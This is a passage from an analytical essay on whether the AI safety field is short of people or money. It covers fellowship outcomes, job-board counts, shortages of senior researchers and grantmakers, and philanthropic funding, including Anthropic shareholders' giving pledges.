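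In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and also found that about 80% were still in AI safety. This is weak evidence that other programmes do as well as MATS, because Clay found these people through LinkedIn and had no formal definition of AI safety work. Clay called the result directional. If the profiles covered half of all alumni, and only 40% of the missing half had stayed in the field, the true share would be 60%.

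Zurek thinks other programmes could easily do worse than MATS. MATS's prestige helps it attract strong applicants and helps its alumni get interviews. Short or remote programmes give fellows less time with a mentor and fewer chances to meet employers. A programme that admits people with little commitment to AI safety will probably lose more of them, although it may do more to change the careers of those who stay. A high placement rate can mean that a programme chose people who would have entered the field anyway.

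The best results may come from fellowships whose host is also hiring. Anthropic reports that more than 40% of its first cohort of fellows joined the company full-time. That is about half of MATS's 80%, but it includes only fellows who got permanent jobs at Anthropic.

Old placement rates are an even poorer guide to 2026, because the number of fellows has grown so much. MATS took four years to train 446 people. If 80% of 2,000 fellows moved into AI safety work within a year, they would add 1,600 people to a field that had 1,100 in 2025 by McAleese's count. The field has never grown nearly that fast. Some fellows will instead return to a degree or another job, and some will take a second fellowship. Clay found that 11% of all alumni, and 20% of alumni of ERA, a programme in Cambridge, had gone on to another fellowship. The total of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows therefore counts some people more than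 once, and the number of different people is somewhat lower.

### How many jobs are open

In *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?* (2023), a self-described outsider to the field counted 110 AI safety and policy roles on 80,000 Hours' job board in May 2023. Of these, 72 were in research or software engineering, though six of those were only invitations to express interest. Just 28 were entry-level posts in the United States, where more than 65,000 people a year were graduating in computer science. If even 1% of those graduates wanted such a post, 650 people would compete for 28 jobs.

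In the second half of 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board showed about 275 open roles at AI safety employers, including 95 safety, policy or security roles at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The true number was probably higher, because the board gave no figure for several employers, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. But the total also includes 26 US policy fellowships and some government jobs in other fields, such as biosecurity. AI Safety Careers' *AI Safety Jobs*, a separate board with different inclusion rules, listed 237.

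80,000 Hours doesn't divide its 275 roles by skill, but past advertisements give a rough idea of the split. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers the AI safety and security roles that appeared on the same board between March 2023 and March 2026. About 43% called for research skills and 20.7% for software engineering. These figures include the 9.9% that called for both, so about 54% called for at least one. If the same shares held in late 2026, about 150 of the 275 open roles were in research or software, roughly twice the 72 in May 2023, and about 57 of the 150 called for software engineering.

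80,000 Hours listed an average of 63 new AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025). The monthly number grew little during 2024, then reached a record in January 2025. 80,000 Hours had become better at finding jobs to list, so the number of jobs probably grew more slowly than the number of listings.

Few of these jobs suit beginners. Most roles in 80,000 Hours' figures were for people with one to nine years of experience. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) took its data directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations, which had a total of 69 open roles on 17 June 2026. Only 6% of the roles, or about four, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Eleven of the 69 stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median among those was four.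 The sample is small and many job titles didn't indicate seniority, but an engineer with five years' experience can apply for more of these jobs than a new graduate can.

### Estimating absorptive capacity

Nobody has measured how many new people AI safety can usefully employ in a year. The closest available figure is how many it has been taking on, which equals its growth plus the leavers it replaces. The table shows this number for the year from September 2025, calculated from the lowest and highest headcounts and growth rates given above and an assumption that 10% of people leave each year.

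| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People in the field, September 2025 | 1,100 | 2,200 |
| Growth over the year | 231 (21%) | 880 (40%) |
| Leavers to replace (10%) | 110 | 220 |
| Newcomers | 341 | 1,100 |

So the field would take on about 350 to 1,100 newcomers a year across all kinds of work. About 70 to 230 of them would be software engineers if engineers' share of newcomers matched their share of Zurek's advertisements.

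Job advertisements offer a rough check on the headcount estimates. Zurek's 3,654 postings over three years average about 1,200 a year. Many of those jobs go to people already in the field, and some stay empty or appear twice. Other jobs never appear on the board. If between a third and two-thirds of the postings each brought in one newcomer, the field would gain about 400 to 800 people a year, which is within the range from the headcounts.

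Even the top of that range is about half the number of fellows expected in 2026, and fellows also compete with people who apply straight from industry or a doctorate. So it is hard to argue that AI safety lacks willing people, or even people with some training. Premise 2 could still be true of particular kinds of worker, such as the senior researchers who would have to supervise the newcomers.

The headcount is the least reliable of the measured inputs, since it began as a set of guesses and might be too low by half. The leaving rate isn't based on data, and raising it from 10% to 20% would add 110 to 220 newcomers to the estimate. Job advertisements are also a doubtful guide to the number of engineers, because many software roles at AI companies require expertise in information security, which most software engineers don't specialise in.

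A more basic problem is that past hiring is not the same as capacity. The field may have had room for more people than it hired, if good applicants were unlucky or employers were too cautious. Or it may have hired more than it could use well, if some new staff had nobody to guide them. Capacity can also change within a year or two. MATS (2026) has moved to three cohorts a year to train more people. It has also opened a residency that, according to Larkin, takes up to 30 researchers a year for six months to two years, at salaries of $155,000 to $285,000. If the field's yearly intake is at the low end of the estimate, those 30 places alone would raise it by almost a tenth.

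## Which skills employers cannot find

Premise 3 is that AI safety lacks people with computer-science skills, among others. In 2021 Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, wrote that it would always have liked more researchers and operations staff, but that a shortage of great engineers was what limited its safety work. People at several other safety organisations had told Jones the same.

This happened because the research changed. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people could do little more than predict what might go wrong with advanced AI. Afterwards they could experiment on a real system, which took custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety had worked on projects of that size. Jones saw no clear division between researchers and engineers at Anthropic, because even a prototype now took serious engineering.

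Jones told engineers to apply if they could write a substantial pull request (a proposed change to shared code) for a major machine-learning library, or could learn to in a month or two. Jones's colleagues spent their days on much the same work. Candidates also had to be easy to work with, and Jones hoped they had thought carefully about AI and the future.

An employee of Cohere, another AI company, replied that its safety team was short of the same kind of engineer. But one reader had just been rejected by Anthropic for a research post, and another, a self-taught web developer, had spent four frustrating years trying to get into the field. Redwood Research had recently received 500 applications for a machine-learning course with 30 places, and told rejected applicants that many of them seemed very promising. So Jones was describing a shortage of great engineers in 2021, when plenty of engineers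 already wanted to work in the field.

### The shortage of supervisors

Employers still want great engineers, but they now put more weight on whether a recruit can work without supervision. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. The interviewees described many talented junior researchers trying to enter the field and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work suffers, even if the organisation has money to hire more of them.

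This shortage could limit growth for years. Suppose 100 senior researchers each supervise five juniors, and one junior in five can supervise others after four years. That adds 100 supervisors in four years. At that rate, the number of supervisors doubles every four years, or grows about 19% a year, however many juniors apply.

Employers respond by hiring people who can set their own research direction and contribute immediately. Because a bad hire would do them serious harm, they trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague whose standards they know, more than credentials, interviews or publications. A few large organisations had room for more people but were instead held back by internal limits on headcount.

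MATS calls research taste perhaps the most essential and elusive skill. This is the ability to choose promising questions, judge how big a project should be and set priorities without constant guidance. Employers also wanted better machine-learning training and several skills that good software engineers already have, including navigating a large codebase, coordinating with other teams, and knowing when code has to last and when it can be thrown away.

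MATS found a sharper division of labour at the leading AI companies than Jones had described. Researchers test new safety ideas, while implementation engineers build those ideas into products without making the model worse at tasks such as coding or following instructions. Implementation seems ideal for experienced software engineers because it takes senior engineering skills that people usually acquire over years in industry. However, the companies fill these posts largely from their existing engineers, who already know the internal systems. An outsider may have to take an ordinary engineering job at the company first, and could end up in capabilities work.

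The interviewees made six recommendations to programmes that train newcomers:

- Observe candidates for longer, because three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.
- Run separate four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let employers assess four to five times as many people.
- Have each fellow's mentor complete a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.
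- Give fellows practice on large shared codebases.
- Place policy fellows inside real policy work, for instance in a congressional office or a government agency.
- Teach the wider strategic picture, including forecasting and the economics of computing.

Three of the six would help employers recognise good people, so part of the apparent shortage may be the problem Gwern describes, that employers can't identify talented people.

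The study summarises impressions without reporting how many interviewees gave each answer. MATS chose the organisations and included fewer from policy. It depends on donations and was asking for more when it published the results, so it benefits from the finding that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. It gains little from the main finding, that employers can't absorb junior researchers, because its own programme produces them.

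### Two employers that tried to grow

METR is the clearest case of an employer that has money but too few people. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 to found it, told Business Insider in August 2026 that METR could raise the funds it needed but was held back by a shortage of talent. It had 35 staff, and Barnes wanted several times as many. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider report. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, particularly about how AI models reason internally.

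Naik's question about why such employers don't pay more applies even at $503,000. METR's *Careers* page describes base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", but its president, Chris Painter, pointed out that METR can't offer shares. A researcher who leaves a leading AI company for METR may still take a large pay cut, because shares in such a company can be worth a great deal. Painter thought that more AI company staff might join if governments set clear rules for testing models, and that the field could then grow very quickly. If he is right, many of the people these employers need are already working elsewhere.

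Some of them may work at other safety organisations. One forum commenter looked through METR's staff list and recognised about half the names as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. When METR hires someone like that, it partly moves the shortage to another organisation. An engineer from outside the field would add to the total number of people working on AI safety, provided METR thought them good enough to hire.

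The UK's AI Security Institute had trouble hiring too, but for a different reason. It wanted people whom AI companies were also pursuing, and who were used to starting work about a week after applying. In 2024 it approached the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that makes sure government jobs are open to fair competition. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the case for special treatment was partly that other government departments didn't have the skills. The Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* says the civil service "simply struggles to recruit" in AI.

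The Commission let the Institute hire a few people without the usual open competition if they passed several technical and behavioural interviews, and later expanded the scheme. Jade Leung, the Institute's chief technology adviser, said the new process had let the Institute compete for highly sought-after people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, agree that the Institute brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. For one technical post, most offers fell between £65,000 and £145,000 plus a generous pension. The top of that range is well under half of METR's highest salary.

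This is evidence against an extreme shortage of suitable people, since a quicker hiring process seems to have found some. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri rely on the Commission's own account of a success in which it had played a part. Neither they nor the Commission says how many posts the Institute failed to fill.

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute listed eight openings, but four only invited expressions of interest. The other four were for an engineering lead, a senior software engineer, the leader of a research project on AI agents, and a research engineer or scientist to test how well AI systems are aligned. Three of these were open to engineers, which supports premise 3, but two of the three were explicitly senior. The exception was the testing team, whose *Expression of Interest- Red Team* page was open to research engineers and scientists at any level.

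### Which gaps a software engineer could fill

How much retraining an engineer needs depends heavily on the role. The times below are rough estimates for someone who already programs well.

| Role | Software engineers most likely to succeed | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | Those experienced with large, complex systems | 2–12 months |
| Senior researcher | Very few without a research record | 3–6 years |
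| Research manager | Team leads and engineering managers | 6–12 months |
| Security engineer | Those already working in security | 1–3 months (2–3 years for others) |
| Technical policy specialist | Those who write clearly and have patience with institutions | 1–2 years, partly in government |
| Operations or programme manager | Those who have run projects and teams | 3–6 months |
| Founder | Those with start-up experience | 1–3 years |

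Research engineering is still the most natural move for software engineers. At the AI Security Institute, research scientists usually choose the questions and design the experiments, while research engineers build the systems that run them and make those systems fast and reliable, though staff can do some of each. Some employers have asked for little knowledge of AI. In 2024 METR advertised for an *Engineering Lead* who could design software well and write clear, correct code, with a salary of about $250,000 to $400,000. It listed machine-learning experience only as "nice to have".

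Employers expect a record of independent work. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that organizations struggled most to find people who care deeply about AI risk and can take responsibility for a piece of work from the start. For engineers, this includes making good architectural decisions about complex systems such as databases and machine-learning pipelines. BlueDot teaches AI safety courses, so it benefits when readers think they need more training. But its interviewees accepted either years of professional experience or a few impressive projects as proof of ability, and neither requires a course.

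Jones's estimate of a month or two of preparation applied to people who were already excellent. Someone who has since made the move advises engineers to allow about a year for both learning and job hunting. Engineers need to understand how language models work, become fluent in PyTorch (the standard library for building them) and learn enough linear algebra to follow the research. A new graduate can learn all this but would still lack the track record employers want. Premise 3 is therefore much stronger for an engineer with five or ten years' experience than for a beginner.

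The evidence of a shortage is strongest for senior researchers. MATS's interviewees, METR and Zurek's review of the earlier literature all point to one, although they probably draw on many of the same people. Few engineers could fill these roles immediately. An engineer who can build the experiments colleagues propose may not know which ones are worth building, and learning to judge that usually takes several projects, including some failures. AI systems haven't supplied this judgement either. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An engineer who wants to become a senior researcher will probably have to spend some years carrying out other people's ideas first.

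Research managers could relieve the shortage of supervisors sooner. They keep projects on schedule, help junior staff with problems that don't need a senior scientist, and coordinate work between teams. MATS found growing demand for them, and 80,000 Hours also describes research management as a bottleneck. An engineering manager already has most of the skills, but has to learn enough of the science to notice when a project is failing. No one has published a count of these vacancies. The total could be small even if each post is very hard to fill, because a team of ten may need only one research manager.

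Security is another promising route, though for fewer people. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account with an AI provider and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security (METR, 2026). Small organisations that test unreleased AI models have secrets worth stealing, so others like METR probably need security help too.

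Security engineers can do much of this work without first becoming AI researchers, but other industries want them too. *AI, Cybersecurity, Data Analysts Most In-Demand Jobs*, in Supply & Demand Chain Executive, reports a survey in which 38% of employers named cybersecurity engineers among the hardest staff to find, almost as many as named AI engineers. The survey wasn't specific to AI safety, but it suggests that safety organisations will have to compete on pay. An ordinary web developer can't quickly fill these jobs, because protecting a system from a determined attacker is a separate profession.

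In policy work, technical knowledge is often the easier part. MATS heard that many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how regulations come into force or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Candidates also needed to explain technical matters to officials, work with people who disagreed with them and accept partial victories. Interviewees thought people learned these things through mentors and government placements, and that reading alone wasn't enough. A software engineer could start in a technical post at a body such as the AI Security Institute and learn there how government works. MATS spoke to few policy employers, so this evidence is weaker than its findings about research.

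New organisations could in principle create jobs for everyone else. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field should do more to produce founders. One objection is that faster growth would bring in weaker researchers. Kidd replies that most clever people don't yet work on AI safety, and that even if average quality fell, the field would achieve more in total. One critic also wanted more founders but thought Kidd's arguments were weak. The critic's main examples of AI safety founders were the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, all of which build the powerful systems that worry safety researchers. The critic also thought the best organisations came from people who had written a lot and understood the problem well.

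Start-up experience therefore gives an engineer only part of what a founder needs. A new research organisation also has to find senior researchers, and if it hires them from existing groups, the field gains fewer junior places than the new organisation creates.

### Are generalists the largest gap?

In spring 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering AI safety, argued that the field most lacked capable generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff, recruiters and founders, rather than researchers or engineers. They had run training programmes for two years and had recently spoken to about 30 senior leaders. They said that research vacancies often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies might attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who were competent, committed to the mission and familiar with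 AI safety.

Kairos and Constellation blamed the training system. More than 20 fellowships prepare people for research, but they counted only about seven for other work, which would train around 300 people in 2026. Ambitious graduates who would make good managers therefore have a strong incentive to apply for research fellowships, and may become mediocre researchers instead.

Kairos and Constellation argue that generalists are harder to find than researchers. This is plausible, and it agrees with 80,000 Hours' reports that organisations struggle to find chief operating officers and chiefs of staff. But Kairos and Constellation made the argument while announcing a three-month residency for generalists, so they had something to gain if people believed it. They also didn't claim that a generalist does more good than a researcher.

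"Largest gap" can also mean either the role that is hardest to fill or the role that needs the most people. If ten organisations each need a chief of staff and no suitable person applies, those posts are harder to fill than 50 posts for senior researchers that each attract two good candidates. But the field still needs far more senior researchers than chiefs of staff. Kairos and Constellation's figures measure how hard each post is to fill, not how many posts there are.

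Employers may also have worsened the shortage by asking for the wrong things. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing*, a post about the supply of generalists, argued that AI safety organisations are too inexperienced to define what they need, and so write poor job descriptions and screen applicants badly. The commenter thought these organisations should learn from research and development teams in older industries. Kairos and Constellation partly agree. They think an experienced accountant, lawyer or human resources manager can usually do the job without knowing much about AI safety, but someone running a research programme needs to know which projects matter.

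Software engineers who have hired people, run large projects and dealt with difficult customers may be very well placed to fill these jobs, but those who have only written code are no better placed than many other graduates. The more experienced engineers mainly need to learn the field, which Kairos and Constellation think even junior people can do fairly quickly. They should probably apply for management and operations posts as well as engineering ones, since competition for management and operations posts appears to be much weaker.

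## How much money there is and whether more would help

Annual donations to AI safety are now more than a hundred times the $11 million that Open Philanthropy thought sufficient in 2015. Premise 2 depends on whether the money has grown faster than the supply of people who can turn it into useful work.

### A surplus, a collapse and a recovery

In 2021, Todd tried to measure this balance for the whole effective altruism movement, in which AI safety was one cause among several, in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*. By his rough guess, donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes, and that sum had grown by 37% a year since 2015. The movement had about 7,400 active members, a number that had recently grown by 10–20% a year.

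He illustrated the gap with partly invented numbers, assuming that 30% of members need a donor to pay them $100,000 a year and that donors can spend 2% of their capital each year without running it down. In 2015, 2,500 members would have needed $75 million a year, and donors with $10 billion could have spent $200 million, leaving a surplus of $125 million. In 2021, 7,500 members would have needed $225 million, and donors with $50 billion could have spent $1 billion, leaving $775 million. In this example, the number of members tripled while the surplus grew sixfold.

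Todd thought the surplus still had uses, since donors could invest it or hire people from outside the movement. But he thought the movement was now even shorter of people who could run big projects, evaluate grants or find ways to spend large sums well.

Most of the $46 billion came from the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Moskovitz and Tuna provide most of the money that Coefficient Giving distributes. Todd warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80%, and in 2022 the exchange collapsed completely because of fraud by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nonprofits had been counting on grants from FTX's Future Fund, and that grants the fund had already paid were clawed back in the bankruptcy.

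Todd's figures imply that FTX accounted for about $18 billion. Taking that out of his example would cut the yearly surplus from $775 million to about $415 million, still more than three times the 2015 figure. On paper, the movement still had plenty of money, but this did little to help an organisation that had just lost its grant, because the remaining big funder had its own priorities and limited staff to consider new applicants.

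### What donors give now

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the previous year. It was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. These totals include large sums for global health and animal welfare.

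An estimate posted in mid-2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many people in the field write, put donations to AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6 billion for 2026, of which $1.2 billion came from Coefficient and $400 million from everyone else. It also estimated that donations had recently been growing by about 60% a year.

The $1.2 billion may be a little high. Coefficient expected to grant about $1 billion for AI work. It also planned to give $1 billion to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, which would leave only $1 billion of its expected $2 billion total for everything else, including AI.

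Even so, $1.6 billion is a lot for such a small field. It comes to between $500,000 and $1.2 million for each of the 1,300 to 3,100 people who probably worked in AI safety by September 2026. Nonprofits have more per person than this, because companies and governments pay many of those people. But the money also has to cover computing and fellows' stipends, and some grants are meant to last several years.

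Funding is still growing faster than the number of workers. If funding grows by 60% a year and the number of workers by 21–40%, funding per worker rises by 14–32% a year. In the two-input model, a worker's value is proportional to money per worker, so the value of an additional worker would rise at the same rate if non-salary spending grew as fast as total spending.

### Anthropic's shares

A much larger sum may be coming, because some of Anthropic's owners have promised to give away a large part of their stakes. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day.

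All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, counted about 1.69 billion shares between them, so the pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each share that newer employees pledge. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund.

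Canelakes (2026) compiled these figures in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, using estimates by the news site TechCrunch for the employees' share. The table values everything at $87.64 a share, the closing price on 23 November.

| Source of giving | Value | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $118 billion | Partly from about May 2027, fully by November 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has announced no timetable |
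| Anthropic's match for employees | $49 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Employees' own pledges | $21 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |

The largest of these is also the least certain. In the filing for its listing, Anthropic called the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders haven't decided the size and timing of each gift or who will receive it. The Public Benefit Fund already has its shares, but Anthropic wholly owns the fund and so still controls them.

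Founders and staff also have to wait before they can sell or give away most of their shares. Staff could sell 10% on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists further batches of 303 million shares on 15 December and 5 January, and of 353 million on 19 January and 2 February, with much larger releases after the company reports its results. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that many employees still can't sell or donate most of their holdings until spring 2027.

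The founders did get some cash immediately. Each sold about 3.38 million shares in the listing for roughly $280 million, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026). If they all gave 80% of that to AI safety, the total would be about $1.6 billion before tax, as much as all donors were expected to give the field in 2026.

They are unlikely to do that, because the donors have many other interests. Anthropic says the Public Benefit Fund could help workers affected by AI or send money directly to particular groups. The company's own recent commitments include $200 million for research on the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

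Donors can also delay by using donor-advised funds, as many do. These accounts let people donate now and choose the charities later. They have no minimum yearly payout, so shares can count as donated for years before any charity receives money.

Berger projected that the whole boom would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which totaled $617 billion in 2025. AI safety would get only part of the new money. The projection builds on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion, which Berger rounded up.

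AI safety would need only 4% of $40 billion to match its present $1.6 billion. But the amount it receives depends just as much on how fast donors spend. In 2021, effective altruism's donors were giving away about 1% of their committed capital each year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield $3.7 billion a year for all causes, and 4% of that would be about $150 million. Berger told Smith that nobody had much idea how large Coefficient might become, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each decide for themselves.

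### What happens if AI shares fall

All these gifts depend on Anthropic's share price. Each $1 fall takes about $3 billion off the total in the table, which is nearly two years of AI safety funding at the current rate. The price swung by more than $30 in the first three days of trading.

A fall would hurt the field most if it hit several donors at once. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies now rises and falls with those companies' valuations. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI chose Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to analyse how a swarm of AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025.

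Even the field's main existing donors have some financial exposure to Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz, the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, invested early in the company. He and Tuna moved the stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. Moskovitz has said that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

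There are two reasons to expect less damage than FTX caused. First, Anthropic sells a real product, and Kaufman, an engineer known for earning to give, pointed out that nobody would claw back donations of shares that employees had earned honestly. Second, donors can sell early and hold other investments. The LessWrong estimate recommended doing so as soon as possible, both because far too much of AI safety donors' money already depends on one company and because a dollar would do more good if Anthropic failed and other donors had less to give.

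A crash would also make money, rather than talent, the scarce input. AI companies would probably hire fewer people and pay them less in shares, so METR and similar employers would find it easier to recruit, but their donors would be poorer. The case for direct work over donating could therefore weaken within months. Todd wrote in 2021 that a fall in technology and cryptocurrency prices would undo some of the shift towards money.

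### Why good projects go unfunded

A project needs someone to decide to fund it, and few people have that job. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that there are the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time AI safety grantmakers worldwide. These are people employed by foundations to find, judge and fund projects, and Hazell had just spent two and a half years as one at Coefficient. Including programme leaders and advisers would raise the estimate only to about 70 to 90. Hazell spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it.

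If 45 grantmakers direct $1.6 billion a year, each is responsible for about $36 million. Hazell spent about a third of the time on other work, such as advising organisations and writing strategy memos. If the others do the same and work 220 days a year, each has to move about $240,000 per day spent on grants. Investigating a $50,000 request for three days takes time the grantmaker could have used to move more than $700,000, so a foundation can reasonably turn down a good small project that it could easily afford.

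Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject proposals that were plausibly good enough, or leave them waiting too long, mostly because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient also paused an open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff to look for projects themselves. This active grantmaking might involve designing a new funding programme, or identifying an organisation the field lacks and persuading someone to found it. MATS began as a student side project with a $250,000 grant from Coefficient in 2019, so an early decision about a small project can matter a lot. Hazell says many promising ideas for new projects never got serious consideration.

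A shortage of grantmakers may be only part of the explanation. When Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, Peter Favaloro, who made its technical safety grants, agreed that the shortage had limited those grants too much. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. Many good projects may not exist until someone helps create them, which takes even more of a grantmaker's time than reading proposals.

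Money can pay for more grantmakers, and Hazell thinks hiring them would attract more donors, since people give more readily when someone competent can find good uses for the money. But grantmaking requires broad knowledge of the field and good judgement about people. Coefficient's hiring rounds were very competitive, yet Hazell still wanted more applicants who knew AI safety well. Foundations therefore compete with research groups for some of the same experienced people.

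The second problem is that the field depends on one funder. Coefficient provides about three-quarters of the $1.6 billion, so if it cut its AI safety grants by a third, the field would lose as much as all other donors give. Coefficient has begun to attract more donors. According to Tuna, on the website of Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, it directed over $200 million from other people in 2025. Roughly 80% of its money still came from one couple.

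An organisation that Coefficient rejects may have few other funders to turn to, even if the rejection was a mistake. Coefficient acknowledged this in October 2025, when it published an appeal for more AI safety funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

Finally, some funders won't support certain kinds of work. Hazell says that donors sometimes have firm objections to projects their grantmakers would like to fund, although this was rarely a serious problem in Hazell's job. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, expects little Anthropic money to reach MIRI or PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Coefficient could also think that other groups would use the money better, and we can't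 tell from a refusal alone which explanation is right.

Some organisations refuse the money. METR tests AI companies' models, so it doesn't accept donations from those companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Taking their money could make METR more reluctant to publish unwelcome findings, and outsiders would trust it less even if it stayed impartial. METR can currently raise what it needs elsewhere, but a smaller group with the same policy might struggle to, however rich Anthropic's staff become.

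### What the next dollar is worth

Hazell believes that the field is still far from being limited by money or ideas. On this view, another donation to a large foundation mostly adds to a backlog of unspent money, while another capable grantmaker could be far more useful.

Suppose a new grantmaker finds $5 million a year of good projects that would otherwise go unfunded, and each dollar spent on them does 20% more good than if the foundation saved it. The grantmaker then does as much good each year as a $1 million donation to the foundation. The 20% is invented, but it shows why a grantmaker can be worth much more than a typical salary even if not every grant is a great success. Hazell, who had just worked in grantmaking and was about to join another funder, had reasons to think well of it. But METR's difficulty in hiring, despite having the money, supports the same view from the employer's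 side.

The person who posted the $1.6 billion estimate on LessWrong agrees that money is plentiful but thinks AI safety donors are spending too little of it. By the poster's rough estimate, each further $1 billion given to the best available nonprofits would lower the chance of an AI takeover by about 0.15 percentage points. Nobody can check this figure, and its author calls many of the estimates unstable.

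The author expects donors to eventually have more than $100 billion for AI safety, in today's money, and calculates that supporting all the nonprofits until superintelligence arrives would cost about $7 billion. The cost estimate assumes that spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows by 60% a year, while donors' investments double every year. Each year's spending then costs 20% less in today's money than the year before (1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8), so the total stays small. If donors have so much more than nonprofits need, they have little reason to hold back from funding good projects now.

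It would be reckless to count on investments doubling every year. With returns of 10%, five years of the same growth in spending would cost about $18 billion in today's money. That is still less than a fifth of $100 billion, so donors could still afford to spend faster. The larger doubt is whether the $100 billion will appear, since much of it depends on Anthropic's share price and on promises that the founders are free to break. The author would also spend much of the remainder on computing power for AI systems that do safety research, which would need far fewer people per dollar.

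Kaufman also reasoned in December 2025 that if a great deal of money will reach the charities he supports next year, his own dollars are worth more before it arrives. If each doubling of funding adds the same amount of progress, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total funding. So if AI safety's funding rose from $1.6 billion to $4 billion a year, an extra dollar would do only 40% as much good as it does now.

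This works only if early donations are spent soon. If a donation sits for two years until a grantmaker has time to allocate it, it may well reach a project at the same time as Anthropic's money. Donors can avoid the wait by giving directly to an organisation with a salary to pay, but they then have to judge the organisation without a grantmaker's help. Some organisations can use the money immediately, as Forethought could in 2025.

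Some of the disagreement is therefore about where donations go. Hazell is probably right about an ordinary gift to a large foundation, which has more money than its staff can carefully spend. Smaller donors can still do a lot of good by funding projects that the foundations had no time to assess or didn't want to support. But such projects are a small part of a field with $1.6 billion a year, and finding them takes some of a good grantmaker's knowledge.

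So Premise 2 holds for grantmakers, senior researchers and research managers, who are hard to find even when there is money to pay them. It is much weaker for junior researchers, because they lack supervisors, and neither more money nor more applicants would fix that quickly.

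## What one additional engineer changes

An engineer who gets a job in AI safety has usually been chosen over another candidate. Premise 4, that the engineer could fill a gap without merely displacing another worker, depends on how good that candidate is and what they do next.

### How the argument changed

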